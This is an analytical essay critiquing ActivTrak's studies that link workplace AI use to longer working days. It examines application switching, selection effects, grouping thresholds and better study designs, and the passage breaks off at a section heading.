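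The October sample may contain more people whose jobs allow long concentration, such as software engineers, but that alone is unlikely to have tripled the average. A change in the calculation is a more likely explanation. For example, the Lab may have left out very short sessions. Sessions of 2, 3, 4, 5, 30 and 46 minutes average 15 minutes, but without the four shortest, the average is 38.

The October figures are at least consistent with each other. At 1.1 switches an hour, the average gap between switches is about 55 minutes. Meetings and chats would break up some of those gaps, so an average session of 38 minutes is plausible. The low switching rate and the long sessions may both result from a definition that ignores most brief interruptions.

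The Lab can still compare groups using an unusual definition, as long as it used the same one for everyone. But the figures don't mean that a typical heavy user works for 38 minutes without glancing at another program.

One or two more breaks in focus a day would also be enough to produce the gap between heavy and light users. Subtracting collaboration and multitasking from productive time in the March report leaves 4 hours 11 minutes of focused time a day, which is about five sessions of the light users' length or between six and seven of the heavy users'. Heavy users, by definition, turned to AI at least five times a day. If the software treats even some of those visits as breaks, the Lab's way of choosing heavy users could have produced the result.

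Such breaks may not be lapses in concentration. An analyst who leaves Excel to ask ChatGPT why a formula fails is still working on the same problem, but under the single-application definition her focus session has ended.

### Embedded and browser-based AI

The study's largest differences in switching are between people who use embedded AI, which is built into their main work program, and people who open AI in a separate browser tab or window. Sugue gives these averages:

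| Group | Application switches an hour |
|---|---|
| Users of embedded AI | 0.6 |
| Users of browser-based AI | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| All heavy users | 1.1 |
| Non-users | 0.95 |
| Software engineers | 0.6 |
| Operations managers | 1.1 |
| Operations managers during heavy coordination | 4.1 |

ActivTrak calls the burden of moving between a task and a separate AI window a "swivel-chair tax", after an office worker turning from one screen to another to copy information. Sugue concludes that how a company deploys AI may matter as much as how many people use it, and that a built-in tool appears less likely to interrupt concentration.

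Sugue also writes that users of browser-based AI switched applications more than four times as often as non-users, but this is true only at the top of the range for AI users. At the bottom, they switched about 1.8 times as often. It is unclear what the range covers. It could reflect differences between jobs, AI tools, levels of use, or quiet and busy periods.

Part of the difference comes from the way the software counts. Suppose two people each ask an AI tool ten questions while writing a report, one using Copilot inside Word and the other using ChatGPT in a browser. The software can count switches only for the second person, though both stopped writing ten times to ask a question and read the answer. The second person has some extra work, such as copying text across and finding her place again, but the number of switches doesn't show how much.

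The counting rule can't explain why users of embedded AI also switched less than people who used no AI. Non-users have no visits to an AI tool to count, so the embedded group must have made fewer switches of other kinds. Embedded AI may have saved them some switches, for instance if an engineer asks an assistant in the code editor instead of searching the web. Or their jobs may involve little switching anyway.

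### Is it the tool or the job?

The figures for software engineers make the second explanation quite plausible. Engineers were more likely to use embedded AI, and they averaged 0.6 switches an hour, the same as users of embedded AI overall. They spent 78.5% of their active time in core coding applications. If most users of embedded AI were engineers, the two averages largely describe the same people.

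The overlap would be even larger if the Lab identified embedded AI by whole programs such as Cursor, because the embedded group would then be almost entirely people who write code.

Operations managers were more likely to use browser-based AI. They spent 75.5% of their active time in core applications, nearly as much as the engineers, but switched almost twice as often. Each employer decides which applications are "core" for a team, so jobs with similar percentages can involve different patterns of work. An engineer may do most core work in one editor, while an operations manager may switch all day among a spreadsheet, a planning tool and a stock system that all count as core.

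Coordinating other people's work involves a lot of switching, with or without AI. ActivTrak's glossary of time measurements gives the example of a project manager who multitasks by moving rapidly between email, project software and chat, and it says that "different roles naturally have different time breakdowns". So when operations managers' switching rises to 4.1 times an hour during heavy coordination, the coordination is a more obvious cause than AI use.

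Still, the difference between operations managers and engineers is too small to explain the whole gap between the tools. Operations managers made 0.5 more switches an hour than engineers, while users of browser-based AI made at least 1.1 more than users of embedded AI. For jobs to explain the whole gap, many users of browser-based AI would have to do work with more switching than operations management. Some probably do, since Hubstaff found that people in sales and marketing, customer success, and administration and HR averaged more than 20 apps a day.

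The operations managers averaged 1.1 switches an hour, well below the lowest figure for browser-based AI, even though theirs is the job that Sugue links with such tools. Many of the managers may have used little AI, or the browser figures may cover only certain periods of the day.

If the heavy users' average switching rate combines embedded users at 0.6 and browser users at 1.7, about 55% of heavy users' time would have to belong to the embedded group. With browser users at 4.2, that share would be 86%. In both cases, most heavy use would be embedded, and engineers could make up a large part of the heavy-user group. This calculation assumes that heavy users of each type of tool switch at the published rates, which may be wrong.

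Comparing people within one job would be a much better test. If engineers who opened AI in a browser switched applications far more than engineers who used it in their editor, the type of tool would be a more convincing explanation. If engineers who used no AI also averaged about 0.6, embedded AI would probably have little to do with engineers' low rate. Sugue and Tech Times UK don't give these figures.

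ActivTrak also has a commercial reason to emphasise the split, because it sells AI Insights, which shows employers who is using what the sales page calls "standalone and embedded tools".

### What does a switch cost?

Recent evidence on the drawbacks of working across several programs comes mainly from companies that sell software. Workday, which makes HR and finance software, surveyed 6,100 professionals for *The Copy/Paste Economy* (2026) and found that 82% spent a lot of time coordinating with other teams, copying data between programs and reconciling conflicting reports. This work took up more than seven hours a week for one in five of them, and for one in four IT staff.

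The survey suggests that poorly connected software can waste a lot of time, which supports the general idea of a swivel-chair tax. But it gives little evidence of how much time a single switch takes, because coordinating with another team takes time even if everyone uses the same program, and two reports can conflict within one system.

In an article on context switching, ActivTrak cites a much larger effect. It says the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg found that people lose 20% of their productivity for each additional task they juggle, and up to 80% when they have five competing tasks. This claim is about having several tasks in progress at once. Someone who opens ChatGPT for help with a report hasn't necessarily taken on another task, so it would be a mistake to apply the 20% to each switch.

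The same article describes a University of California, Irvine study in which people who were often interrupted worked faster to make up for it. If that is typical, interruptions may do harm without lengthening the working day. ActivTrak cites the study in arguing that switching lowers the quality of work, which its own software doesn't measure.

ActivTrak says on a support page that studies suggest people need at least 20 minutes of uninterrupted focus to concentrate properly. In the October figures, heavy and light users both averaged well over 20 minutes, so the typical session in either group was long enough by this standard. The March report's average of 13 minutes was too short, so the choice of definition matters more here than the difference between the groups.

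As a rough estimate, if each switch disrupts work for three minutes, the time that ActivTrak's software allows for attention residue, heavy users' additional 0.15 switches an hour would disrupt 27 seconds of work an hour, or just under four minutes in an 8.4-hour day. Two extra switches a day would each have to take up about 24 minutes to explain a working day that is 48 minutes longer. Switching is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for AI users' longer days.

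The type of AI tool could matter much more. Users of browser-based AI made between 1.1 and 3.6 more switches an hour than users of embedded AI. At three minutes each, the extra switches would add up to between 28 and 91 minutes in an 8.4-hour day. But that time could be attributed to browser-based AI only if the tools, and not the users' jobs, caused the extra switching.

The three minutes is also a software setting, not a measurement of lost time, and people can get useful work done in the minutes after a switch. On the other hand, if the Lab counted only major departures from a task, each one might disrupt work for more than three minutes, and brief switches, which the study left out, could have risen more than the recorded ones.

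## Does AI use lengthen the day, or do people with long days use more AI?

Mauch's statement that AI "contributes to longer workdays" implies that AI users' days would have been shorter without AI. ActivTrak couldn't observe those days, so it used non-users' days as a stand-in. That works only if both groups would have kept the same hours without AI. They probably wouldn't have, and differences between the people likely account for most of the gap, though AI may still have added some time.

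The gap is the sum of two quantities:

*gap = AI's effect on its users' days + the difference that would have existed without AI*

Researchers call the difference that would have existed without AI a selection effect. At the bottom of the published range, AI users averaged 8.4 hours, 48 minutes more than non-users. If the users would have averaged 7.6 hours without AI, then AI added all 48 minutes. If they would have averaged 8.2 hours, AI added 12 minutes and selection accounts for the other 36. If they would have averaged 8.8 hours, AI shortened their days by 24 minutes. The study would report the same gap in all three cases. A bigger sample would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't separate AI's effect from selection.

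AI use could even shorten the working day. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that people who had used generative AI in the week before a survey reported an average cut of 3.8% in their working time, though about half reported almost no change and a few reported an increase. If ActivTrak's 8.4-hour group had saved 3.8%, their days would have been about 8.7 hours without AI, and selection would have to account for 68 minutes, more than the whole gap. But this is weak evidence about the length of a day, because people can fill the time they save with other work.

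Published criticism of the study on this point is brief. Gil and Tech Times UK each mention that people with long days may be more likely to take up AI, and neither article includes a reply from ActivTrak. Both quote Mauch's explanation to Bloomberg that in a productivity-driven economy "if we get some, we want more". Her remark is consistent with either direction. She seems to mean that AI use comes first and the appetite for more work follows, but people who already have that appetite are also the most likely to try a tool that promises more output.

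### Who uses AI at work?

A lawyer with forty contracts to review by Friday has more reason to try ChatGPT than a colleague with four, and she would have worked late that week anyway. ActivTrak's March report describes AI users in a similar way, stating that "high-performing employees are adopting it and doing more". If high performers already worked longer days, they would have made the AI groups' days longer even if AI had no effect.

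AI users also differ from non-users in education. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, including 20,275 workers. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% used AI in their jobs at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. The gap is probably smaller among ActivTrak's knowledge workers, since the survey also covered people in jobs such as hospitality. But if people with graduate degrees hold more of the senior posts with long hours, some of the difference in hours between AI users and non-users comes from those posts.

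*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of generative AI in European workplaces, notes that older workers are consistently less likely to use it. It is hard to guess whether a difference in age between the groups makes AI users' days longer or shorter.

The type of job matters too. An analyst who spends the whole day in spreadsheets has more uses for AI than a construction manager who does an hour of paperwork and then goes out to the site. The software may also record a short day for the manager. Part-time staff would also lower the non-users' average, if the Lab included them.

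ActivTrak's March report, which also measured the workday from first to last activity, found an average of 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025. The AI users' range in October, from 8 hours 24 minutes to 9 hours 6 minutes, includes that average. The non-users' average of 7 hours 36 minutes is more than an hour below it. The two samples differ, so this rough comparison isn't proof, but it suggests that the AI users had days of ordinary length and that the non-users' short days need explaining.

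The trend in that report also fits poorly with a large effect. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of employees using AI rose from 53% to 80%. If AI added 48 minutes to each user's day, the new users alone should have lengthened the average workday by about 13 minutes, but it shrank by 9 minutes. Other changes, such as where people worked, could have hidden an increase, and people used AI much more in 2026 than in 2023.

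Light users are perhaps the best evidence for selection. If the published range covers the averages of all three groups of AI users, light users averaged at least 8.4 hours. They spent less than 10 minutes a day on AI, so for AI to explain their longer days, each minute of use would have had to add nearly five minutes. It seems more likely that most people who occasionally open ChatGPT work full-time at a computer, and that a smaller share of those who never open it do. The argument would be weaker if many light users relied heavily on embedded AI or agents that the software missed.

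### Employers that push AI

Some of the gap may come from differences between companies. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tracked people at 66 large companies after giving them Microsoft's Copilot. On average, people used it in 6% of weeks at the company with the lowest use and 75% at the company with the highest. The company people worked for alone explained about 26% of the variation in their use, compared with about 12% for how much they had emailed, met and written beforehand.

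Companies where more people use AI may also have longer working days. Suppose two companies have the same number of staff. Everyone at the first works 9 hours a day and 80% use AI, while everyone at the second works 7.5 hours and 20% use AI. Across both companies, AI users average 8.7 hours and non-users 7.8, a gap of 54 minutes, even though users and non-users within each company work the same hours. ActivTrak pooled people from 467 companies, and the press accounts don't say whether it adjusted for differences between employers.

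Lazer and colleagues found signs of such a pattern. Among workers who said that almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it. This could mean that demanding employers push workers to use AI, or that employers become more demanding once they have it.

If employers do become more demanding because of AI, the October comparison could understate the effect. A manager who raises everyone's targets after buying Copilot also lengthens the days of staff who never use it. Their longer days would raise the non-users' average and narrow the gap between the two groups.

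### The problem with grouping people by minutes

People with long days are more likely to meet the Lab's definition of a heavy user. Two people might each spend 9% of the day on AI. One has a 7.6-hour day and uses AI for 41 minutes, which makes her a regular user. The other has a 9.1-hour day and uses AI for 49 minutes, which makes him a heavy user if he does so in at least five sessions. The study would then show a longer day for the heavy user, even if AI had not changed either person's hours.

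The headline gap of 90 minutes could appear even if AI had no effect on the length of the day. Suppose that everyone spends 9% of the day on AI, in at least five sessions, and that working days are spread evenly between 7 and 10 hours. Everyone whose day is longer than 8 hours 20 minutes then uses AI for more than 45 minutes and counts as a heavy user. The heavy users' days average 9 hours 10 minutes and the regular users' 7 hours 40 minutes, a gap of 90 minutes.

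The problem is smaller among real people because they differ far more in how much they use AI than in how long they work. Suppose the spread of day lengths stays the same, but the share of the day spent on AI follows an exponential distribution with an average of 3%, so that most people use it a little and a few use it a lot. Heavy users' days would then be about 20 minutes longer than light users', which is still more than many plausible effects of AI. This calculation leaves out the rule about sessions.

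The minute thresholds can't explain the gap between AI users and non-users, though, because they only sort people who already use AI. They could widen the range among those users, which runs from 8.4 to 9.1 hours. But if the heavy users were the group at 8.4 hours, as the after-hours figures hint, something else outweighed the thresholds' effect.

The comparison with non-users has a milder version of the same problem if the Lab sorted each day separately. Someone with a 10% chance of opening an AI tool in any given hour has a 55% chance of doing so in a 7.6-hour day and a 62% chance in a 9.1-hour day. If the Lab instead sorted people by their use over six months, the difference would almost vanish, because nearly everyone with that habit would use AI at least once.

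Measuring AI use as a percentage of the working day, instead of in minutes, would create the opposite bias. Forty-five minutes of AI use is 10.7% of a 7-hour day but 8.3% of a 9-hour day, so a 10% cut-off would put only the person with the shorter day in the top group. ActivTrak's July analysis defined its most advanced users partly by a "dwell time" above 10%, apparently a share of their time. Altemus reported that these users' days averaged 6 hours 46 minutes, 19 minutes shorter than those of the group below. Altemus took this as a sign that deep use of AI saves time, but the cut-off alone could have produced some of the difference.

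### How good is the case that AI is the cause?

The study uses recorded behaviour, so AI enthusiasts can't have exaggerated their hours. But even perfect records of people's working days don't show why some days are longer than others.

The number of employers helps a little more, because with 467 companies, one firm's busy season or unusual schedule can't have produced the result unless that firm supplied a large part of the sample. But adding companies wouldn't remove a pattern that recurs at most of them, as it would if engineers used more AI and worked longer hours than administrators at nearly every firm.

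The strongest point in favor of AI use lengthening the day is that research with other designs agrees. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Because exposure depends on occupation, a few ambitious people seeking out AI can't explain the link. But exposure isn't the same as use, most of those years came before ChatGPT, and the exposed occupations may have become busier for other reasons.

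*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is closer to ActivTrak's subject. It followed the same software developers before and after they adopted AI and found that the time from their first to last recorded action each day grew by about 40 minutes. The share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Because the paper compares each developer with his or her own past, fixed traits such as ambition can't explain the change.

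But that study estimated working hours from events such as submitting or reviewing code, and it warns that its measures overstate any change in hours. A developer who submits code more often leaves more timestamps, so the first and last of the day tend to be further apart even if she works the same hours as before. ActivTrak's software has much less of this problem because it records all keyboard and mouse activity. Since the two studies have different errors, their agreement carries some weight, but not enough to show that AI caused most of ActivTrak's gap.

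### What would separate the explanations?

ActivTrak could learn a good deal by comparing people with the same job at the same company. This would remove the effect of employers that combine AI with long hours, and most of the difference between engineers and administrators. If the gap fell from 48 minutes to 10, differences between jobs and employers would explain most of it. The cause of the remaining 10 minutes would still be uncertain, because the more motivated of two accountants at the same company may be the one who uses AI. In Dillon and colleagues' data, people's employer, earlier work patterns and share of colleagues with Copilot together explained only about 30% of the variation in use, so personal differences could still matter a lot after matching people on such factors.

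Following people over time controls for personal differences that stay constant. ActivTrak's March report compared 10,584 people before and after they started using AI, but a comparison group is also necessary because hours change for everyone. Suppose that new AI users' days grow from 8.5 to 8.8 hours, while those of similar colleagues who haven't started using AI grow from 8.1 to 8.3. The new users gained 18 minutes and their colleagues 12, so the estimated effect is 6 minutes.

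The correction can be large. In the study of software developers, submitted code changes rose by about 36% when the developers adopted AI. Adjusting for factors that affected everyone in a given calendar month reduced the increase to about 15%.

Even with a comparison group, this method fails if people start using AI just as their work gets busier. An accountant who first tries AI in the week before a tax deadline would appear to work longer because of it. The method works better when the timing of her access to AI is unrelated to her workload.

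*When Less Is More* (2026) studied a company that had told staff to make 200 queries to an AI assistant, then cut the target to 100 at different times in different branches. The study compared employees in branches that had switched with those in branches still on the old target in the same month. It measured AI use and sales, but the same comparison would work for hours, provided that hours in the two sets of branches would have changed by the same amount without the switch.

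*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of employment, used the timing of companies' scheduled GitHub contract reviews to predict when they would adopt GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. For each company, it used the date of the first review after Copilot's launch. To apply this method to working hours, a researcher would divide the review's effect on the length of the working day by its effect on AI use. If reviews raised the share of staff using AI by 20 percentage points and lengthened the average day by 3 minutes, the estimated effect would be 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15 minutes a day for each person who took up AI because of the review. This assumes that reviews affect hours only through AI. The estimate would be wrong if companies also used reviews to buy other software that changed how people worked.

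Randomly assigning the tool is the most convincing design, and Dillon and colleagues showed that it is feasible in ordinary offices. In their trial of 7,137 workers, half received Copilot for six months and the rest carried on as before. Companies could buy only 300 licences each at the time, so most staff would have gone without it anyway.

Many people given Copilot rarely used it, and comparing only the frequent users with everyone else would have reintroduced selection bias. The researchers therefore compared everyone offered Copilot with everyone not offered it, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect of regular use. People offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and the estimated reduction from regular use was 3.6 hours. Those offered it also spent 18 fewer minutes a week on email outside working hours. That is the opposite of what Mauch's claim would suggest.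 However, email is only one part of after-hours work, and Microsoft, which sells Copilot, helped run the trial.

A trial of workday length wouldn't have to be huge. If people's average workday spans have a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, about 565 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-minute effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the offer of an AI tool led only half of the group to start using it, the average effect would halve and the trial would need four times as many people. By 2026 it would also be hard to find office workers who had no other AI tool, which would further shrink the difference between the groups.

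A trial that randomises individuals, as the Copilot trial did, would also miss the effect if AI lengthens days mainly by raising what employers expect of everyone. The typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool, so managers had little reason to expect more from the whole team. An employer could test for this effect by giving AI to whole departments on dates chosen at random and comparing the hours of all their staff, including those who never use it.

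## Why do ActivTrak's own studies point in different directions?

Between March 2025 and October 2026, ActivTrak published four sets of figures on AI and the length of the working day. They seem to contradict one another mostly because the studies compared different groups. The rest of the apparent conflict probably comes from changes in how the Productivity Lab measured the day and sorted people by AI use.

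The earliest figures are in ActivTrak's annual report, *State of the Workplace* (2025). The July 2026 figures are in *AI Adoption Maturity 1H 2026* (Altemus, 2026), an updated version of the blog article on the Lab's July data.

| Published | People and companies | Period | What the Lab compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 218,900 at 777 | January 2022 to December 2024 | AI users and non-users | AI users' days were 8 minutes longer |
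| March 2026 | 163,638 at 1,111 | January 2023 to December 2025 | All employees in 2023 and in 2025 | The average day became 2% shorter |
| July 2026 | 120,620 at 1,009 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Deep and moderate AI users | Deep users' days were 19 minutes shorter |
| October 2026 | 9,140 at 467 | April to September 2026 | AI users and non-users | AI users' days were 48 to 90 minutes longer |

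Only the March 2025 and October 2026 studies compare AI users with non-users, and in both the AI users had longer days. The March 2026 figure covers AI users and non-users together. Days can get shorter across the whole group while AI users still have longer days than non-users.

The July analysis compared workday spans among AI users. Altemus gave no span for non-users, so deep users' days could have been shorter than moderate users' and still longer than non-users'. The Lab did compare the productive time of AI users and non-users, and found that users had 17 more minutes a day, a difference in the same direction as the October study's.

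The July and October findings may even be consistent for the most intensive users. The after-hours figures in the October study suggest that heavy users' workdays averaged about 8.4 hours, which would be the shortest of the three AI groups.

### From 8 minutes to 48 or more

The two comparisons of AI users with non-users still differ greatly in size. The gap had also changed before, narrowing from more than 60 minutes to 8 as AI spread, according to the 2025 report. The share of employees using AI rose by 107% to 58%, so it started at about 28%.

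A selection effect would explain the narrowing well. ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of 2022, so the people who used AI at work that year were probably an unusual group, and their days may already have been long. The difference would then have shrunk as ordinary workers started using AI too.

Selection could also explain why the gap was wide again in 2026. When most people use AI, part-timers and people who do little of their work at a computer may make up a larger share of the non-users.

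A difference in the samples or the measurements is a more likely explanation than AI having a bigger effect in 2026 because people used it more. In 2024, people spent nearly 10 minutes a day on AI tools, and AI users' days were 8 minutes longer than non-users'. October's light users spent a similar amount of time on AI, but their days were at least 48 minutes longer if the published range includes them.

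### Did the July study measure the same kind of day?

In the July study, deep users worked an average day of 6 hours 46 minutes and moderate users 7 hours 5 minutes. Both figures are well below the shortest average in the October study, which was 7 hours 36 minutes for non-users. The two studies overlap by three months, so people's habits are unlikely to have changed this much.

The workday spans in July are also surprisingly close to productive time. AI users averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time that month. If deep users matched that average, they had 12 minutes a day left for lunch, breaks and everything else. The averages in the March 2026 report leave 2 hours 8 minutes for the same things.

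It seems implausible that deep and moderate users had much less productive time than other AI users. For both groups to have 2 hours 8 minutes of other time, the remaining AI users would have to average about 7 hours 33 minutes of productive time, over two and a half hours more than the moderate users.

A better explanation is that the July "workday span" leaves out breaks. ActivTrak's reports also measure total time, the time a person spends on a computer screen. In the March 2026 report, productive time was 95% of total time, which puts total time at about 6 hours 57 minutes a day, between the two July figures. If the Lab used something like total time in July, deep users spent less time at their screens than moderate users, but they may not have finished work any earlier.

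In a note in its July press release, ActivTrak tells readers to compare figures only within that report, and not with data published "prior or concurrently", because of the metric definitions.

ActivTrak may also have changed its definition of an AI user. It reported that 80% of employees used AI in 2025, but *What 120,620 workers reveal about AI maturity*, by its chief executive (Farris, 2026), put the figure at 43% in the July data. The March figure may count anyone who used AI at any point in the year, and the July figure only those who used it in a single quarter. If so, some of July's non-users would have counted as users in March.

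### The before-and-after comparison

The March 2026 report also contains ActivTrak's most widely quoted evidence that AI adds to people's work. The Lab compared the computer activity of 10,584 people at 376 companies in the 180 days before they started using AI and the 180 days after. Time spent rose in every category of work it measured, by 27% to 346%. Time on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools, such as accounting software, by 94%. ActivTrak concluded, "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads."

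These results are too large to be changes in how people spent an average day. If every kind of work had grown by at least 27%, someone who started with 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time would have ended with at least 8 hours 23 minutes. In the July data, AI users had only 17 minutes more productive time than non-users.

In the same list of results, total collaboration time rose by only 5%. Collaboration consists of meetings and chat, so the total can't have risen by 5% if both rose by 27% or more.

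Even if meetings were not one of the measured categories, the numbers are hard to reconcile. If meeting time stayed the same and a 145% rise in chat raised total collaboration time by only 5%, chat must have started at about 3.4% of the total, or less than two minutes out of a typical 52. If chat started at a more realistic 20%, meeting time must have fallen by 30%, but ActivTrak reports that no activity decreased.

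The Lab may have averaged each person's percentage change, which gives great weight to people who started near zero. Suppose three people each spend an hour a day on chat both before and after they start using AI, while a fourth goes from 2 minutes to 10. The fourth person's time rises by 400%, so the average change is 100%. But their total time rises only from 182 minutes to 190, or about 4%.

The time people spend in a whole category of software can also start small. If they spent one minute a day in it, a 346% rise would add only about three and a half minutes. ActivTrak doesn't give the starting times or name the category that grew by 346%.

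Changes in recording could have raised every category at once. If a company installed the software 90 days before an employee first used AI, her "before" period would contain half as many days of data as her "after" period. If the Lab compared totals instead of daily averages, all her activities would appear to double, even if she worked as before. The same would happen to a new employee who started using AI three months into the job. This could account for increases of around 100%, but not for a range of 27% to 346%. New rules for classifying websites could explain some of the variation, because time on previously unclassified websites would appear as new work.

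The time of year is unlikely to matter much. In 2024, the average workday ranged from 8 hours 35 minutes to 9 hours depending on the month, a difference of about 5%.

### Was there a control group?

ActivTrak describes no control group for the before-and-after comparison, so the increases may include changes that were happening to everyone.

Collaboration time, for example, rose by 34% across the whole March sample between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow by about 8% in the roughly six months between the midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods. Among new AI users it rose by 5%, slightly less than that. So on the one measure with an obvious benchmark, there is no sign that starting to use AI made people collaborate more.

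Some people may also have started using AI just as their jobs grew, for instance after a promotion.

The March report does compare AI users with non-users on daily focus time, which fell by 9%, or 23 minutes, for AI users and hardly changed for non-users. But this seems to be a separate analysis, because ActivTrak's press release, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), attaches the footnote about the 10,584 people only to the increases by category. If the focus figures instead compare all AI users in 2023 with all AI users in 2025, the people who joined the group in between could have caused some of the fall.

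Press coverage blurred this distinction. Newport, in *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*, praised the study for tracking individuals before and after they began using AI, then quoted the Wall Street Journal's comparison of AI users' focus time with that of non-users. A reader could easily conclude that the non-users were a control group for the whole study. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees*, presented the increases as an effect of AI and linked them to a 9% fall in the length of focus sessions. That figure covers all employees, including those who never used AI.

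### What the July stages mean

For the July analysis, the Lab sorted AI users into three stages of "maturity". Non-users were at stage 0.

| Stage | What people are supposed to do with AI | How the Lab identified them | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research assistance | Ask questions and look things up | Occasional use, or regular use for up to 10% of their time | 26.8% |
| 2. Task execution | Draft text and complete routine tasks, then check the result | Daily use for a moderate share of time, or fewer daily interactions | 13.9% |
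| 3. Workflow integration | Use AI for several steps of a process and approve the results | Frequent daily use for more than 10% of their time, with many interactions | 2.0% |

The 10% refers to "dwell time", which Altemus defines as active, focused time inside an AI application. Altemus doesn't say what the 10% is a share of, though active computer time seems likely.

The stages are named for what people do with AI, but the Lab sorted people by how often and how long they used it. Someone who spends an hour a day asking ChatGPT factual questions could reach stage 3, "workflow integration", while a colleague who has automated half her job with a few short requests could be at stage 1.

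Altemus presents the shorter days at stage 3 under the heading "Deep integration drives shorter workdays." But the press release says only that deep integration "may correlate with work efficiency rather than overwork".

Altemus also cites the share of stage 3 users with "healthy utilization", which was 69.4%, almost the same as the 69.2% of non-users. Utilisation compares a person's productive hours with a goal, and the July release puts the healthy range at 4 to 9 productive hours a day. The percentage doesn't show whether the other 31% worked too much or too little. The two figures would still match if most of the remaining stage 3 users had more than nine productive hours and most of the remaining non-users had fewer than four.

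ActivTrak's staff also tend to interpret opposite results as good news. Altemus calls AI users' extra 17 minutes of productive time a "productivity advantage", although that figure measures time in work applications, not output. In *The ActivTrak AI Adoption Maturity Model*, Aldrete describes a customer service organisation where utilisation fell as people moved to stages 1 and 2, and calls the fall a sign that they were handing low-value work to AI. Either interpretation could be right, but if both more and less recorded work count as progress, the hours can't show whether AI is helping.

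The Lab already has the data to test Altemus's claim about shorter days, because it followed the same 120,620 people for three quarters. The number at stage 3 rose from 1,739 to 2,369 between the first and second quarters of 2026, and about 70% of stage 3 users stayed there from one quarter to the next, which implies about 1,150 new arrivals. If deep AI use shortens the day, these people's days should have shortened relative to those of similar people who stayed at stage 2. Altemus instead compares the average length of the day among people at different stages.

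### The 7–10% "sweet spot"

In its March 2026 report, ActivTrak called spending 7–10% of work hours in AI tools a "sweet spot". People in this range had the highest productivity of any group, at 95%, but they made up only 3% of AI users.

The advantage may be tiny. The same report gives 95% as the whole workforce's productivity efficiency, the share of screen time spent in applications and websites classed as work. If the two figures use the same measure, the best group matched the average to the nearest percentage point. Rounding could hide a lead of at most one point, or about four minutes a day.

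Even a larger advantage would be weak evidence of how much people got done. Time in an approved AI tool normally counts as productive, so a person who replaces ten minutes of online shopping with ten minutes of ChatGPT raises this score, whatever they use ChatGPT for.

ActivTrak's three studies in 2026 don't share a definition of heavy AI use. In a seven-hour day at a screen, 7–10% is 29 to 42 minutes. Someone who used AI for 35 minutes every day would be in the most productive group in the March study, at stage 1 or 2 in the July study, and a regular user in the October study.

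### How the grouping rule could reverse the result

The July analysis sorted people partly by the share of their time spent on AI, while the October study used minutes. This difference alone could make intensive AI users' days look short in one study and long in the other.

Grouping people by the share of their day spent using AI makes those with short days more likely to fall into a higher-use group, while grouping by minutes does the same for those with long days. Someone with a day of 6 hours 46 minutes, the July average for deep users, needs about 41 minutes of AI use to pass the 10% threshold for stage 3. Someone with a 9.1-hour day, at the top of the October range, needs about 55 minutes. Using AI for 45 minutes would therefore be enough for the first person but not for the second.

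With the right pair of people, the two rules give opposite answers from identical records:

| | Working day | AI use | Over 45 minutes? | Over 10% of the day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst | 7 hours | 44 minutes | No | Yes (10.5%) |
| An engineer | 9 hours | 50 minutes | Yes | No (9.3%) |

Grouped by minutes, the more intensive AI user has the longer day. Grouped by share, the more intensive user has the shorter one.

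A rough calculation suggests the effect could be large enough to matter in July. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's hours, and AI users' days are spread evenly between 5.5 and 8.5 hours. Suppose also that their AI use averages 14 minutes a day and follows an exponential distribution, unrelated to the length of the day. About 5% of them would then spend more than 10% of the day on AI, close to the 4.6% of AI users who were at stage 3 in July. This group's days would average 6 hours 41 minutes, compared with 6 hours 53 minutes for people who spend 5–10% of the day on AI. The grouping rule alone would therefore produce a 12-minute gap, compared with the 19 minutes Altemus reported.

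This explanation is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it. The calculation leaves out the July rules about frequent use and number of interactions. Those rules may favour people with longer days, which would reduce the gap. The effect could also be smaller if the Lab measured dwell time as a share of something other than the length of the day.

The Lab could find out how much the rule matters by sorting the October sample by share and the July sample by minutes.

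## What do other studies find about AI and hours worked?

Independent studies differ on whether AI lengthens the working day. An American study of time diaries found longer hours in occupations more exposed to AI. The larger of its two main estimates is about 45 minutes a working day, half of ActivTrak's "up to 90" minutes. A Danish study that tracked AI users through official records found no change in hours. In surveys, most people who use AI say it saves them time.

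These results conflict less than they seem to, because time saved on a task, total hours worked and output are different quantities. Suppose an analyst's weekly report takes her two hours with ChatGPT instead of three. If she goes home an hour early, she works less and her output stays the same. If she starts another report instead, her output rises and her hours don't change. If she spends the hour at the gym and then returns to her desk, she works less, but the span that ActivTrak measures is as long as before. If her manager gives her two more reports, she works longer even though each report takes less time.

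For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, economists at the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who used generative AI reported how it had changed the time they needed for each of their main tasks and, separately, estimated their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.008, so people who saved a lot of time were no more likely to produce more than people who saved none.

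The paper concludes that workers took the gains mainly as "on-the-job leisure", meaning breaks and idle time at work, but its figures support this only in part. The share of work time users spent this way rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about six minutes of an eight-hour day, while the average time saving of 3.8% would free about 18 minutes. Some people may have gone home earlier, or the survey answers may have been too imprecise for the two figures to match.

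### American time diaries

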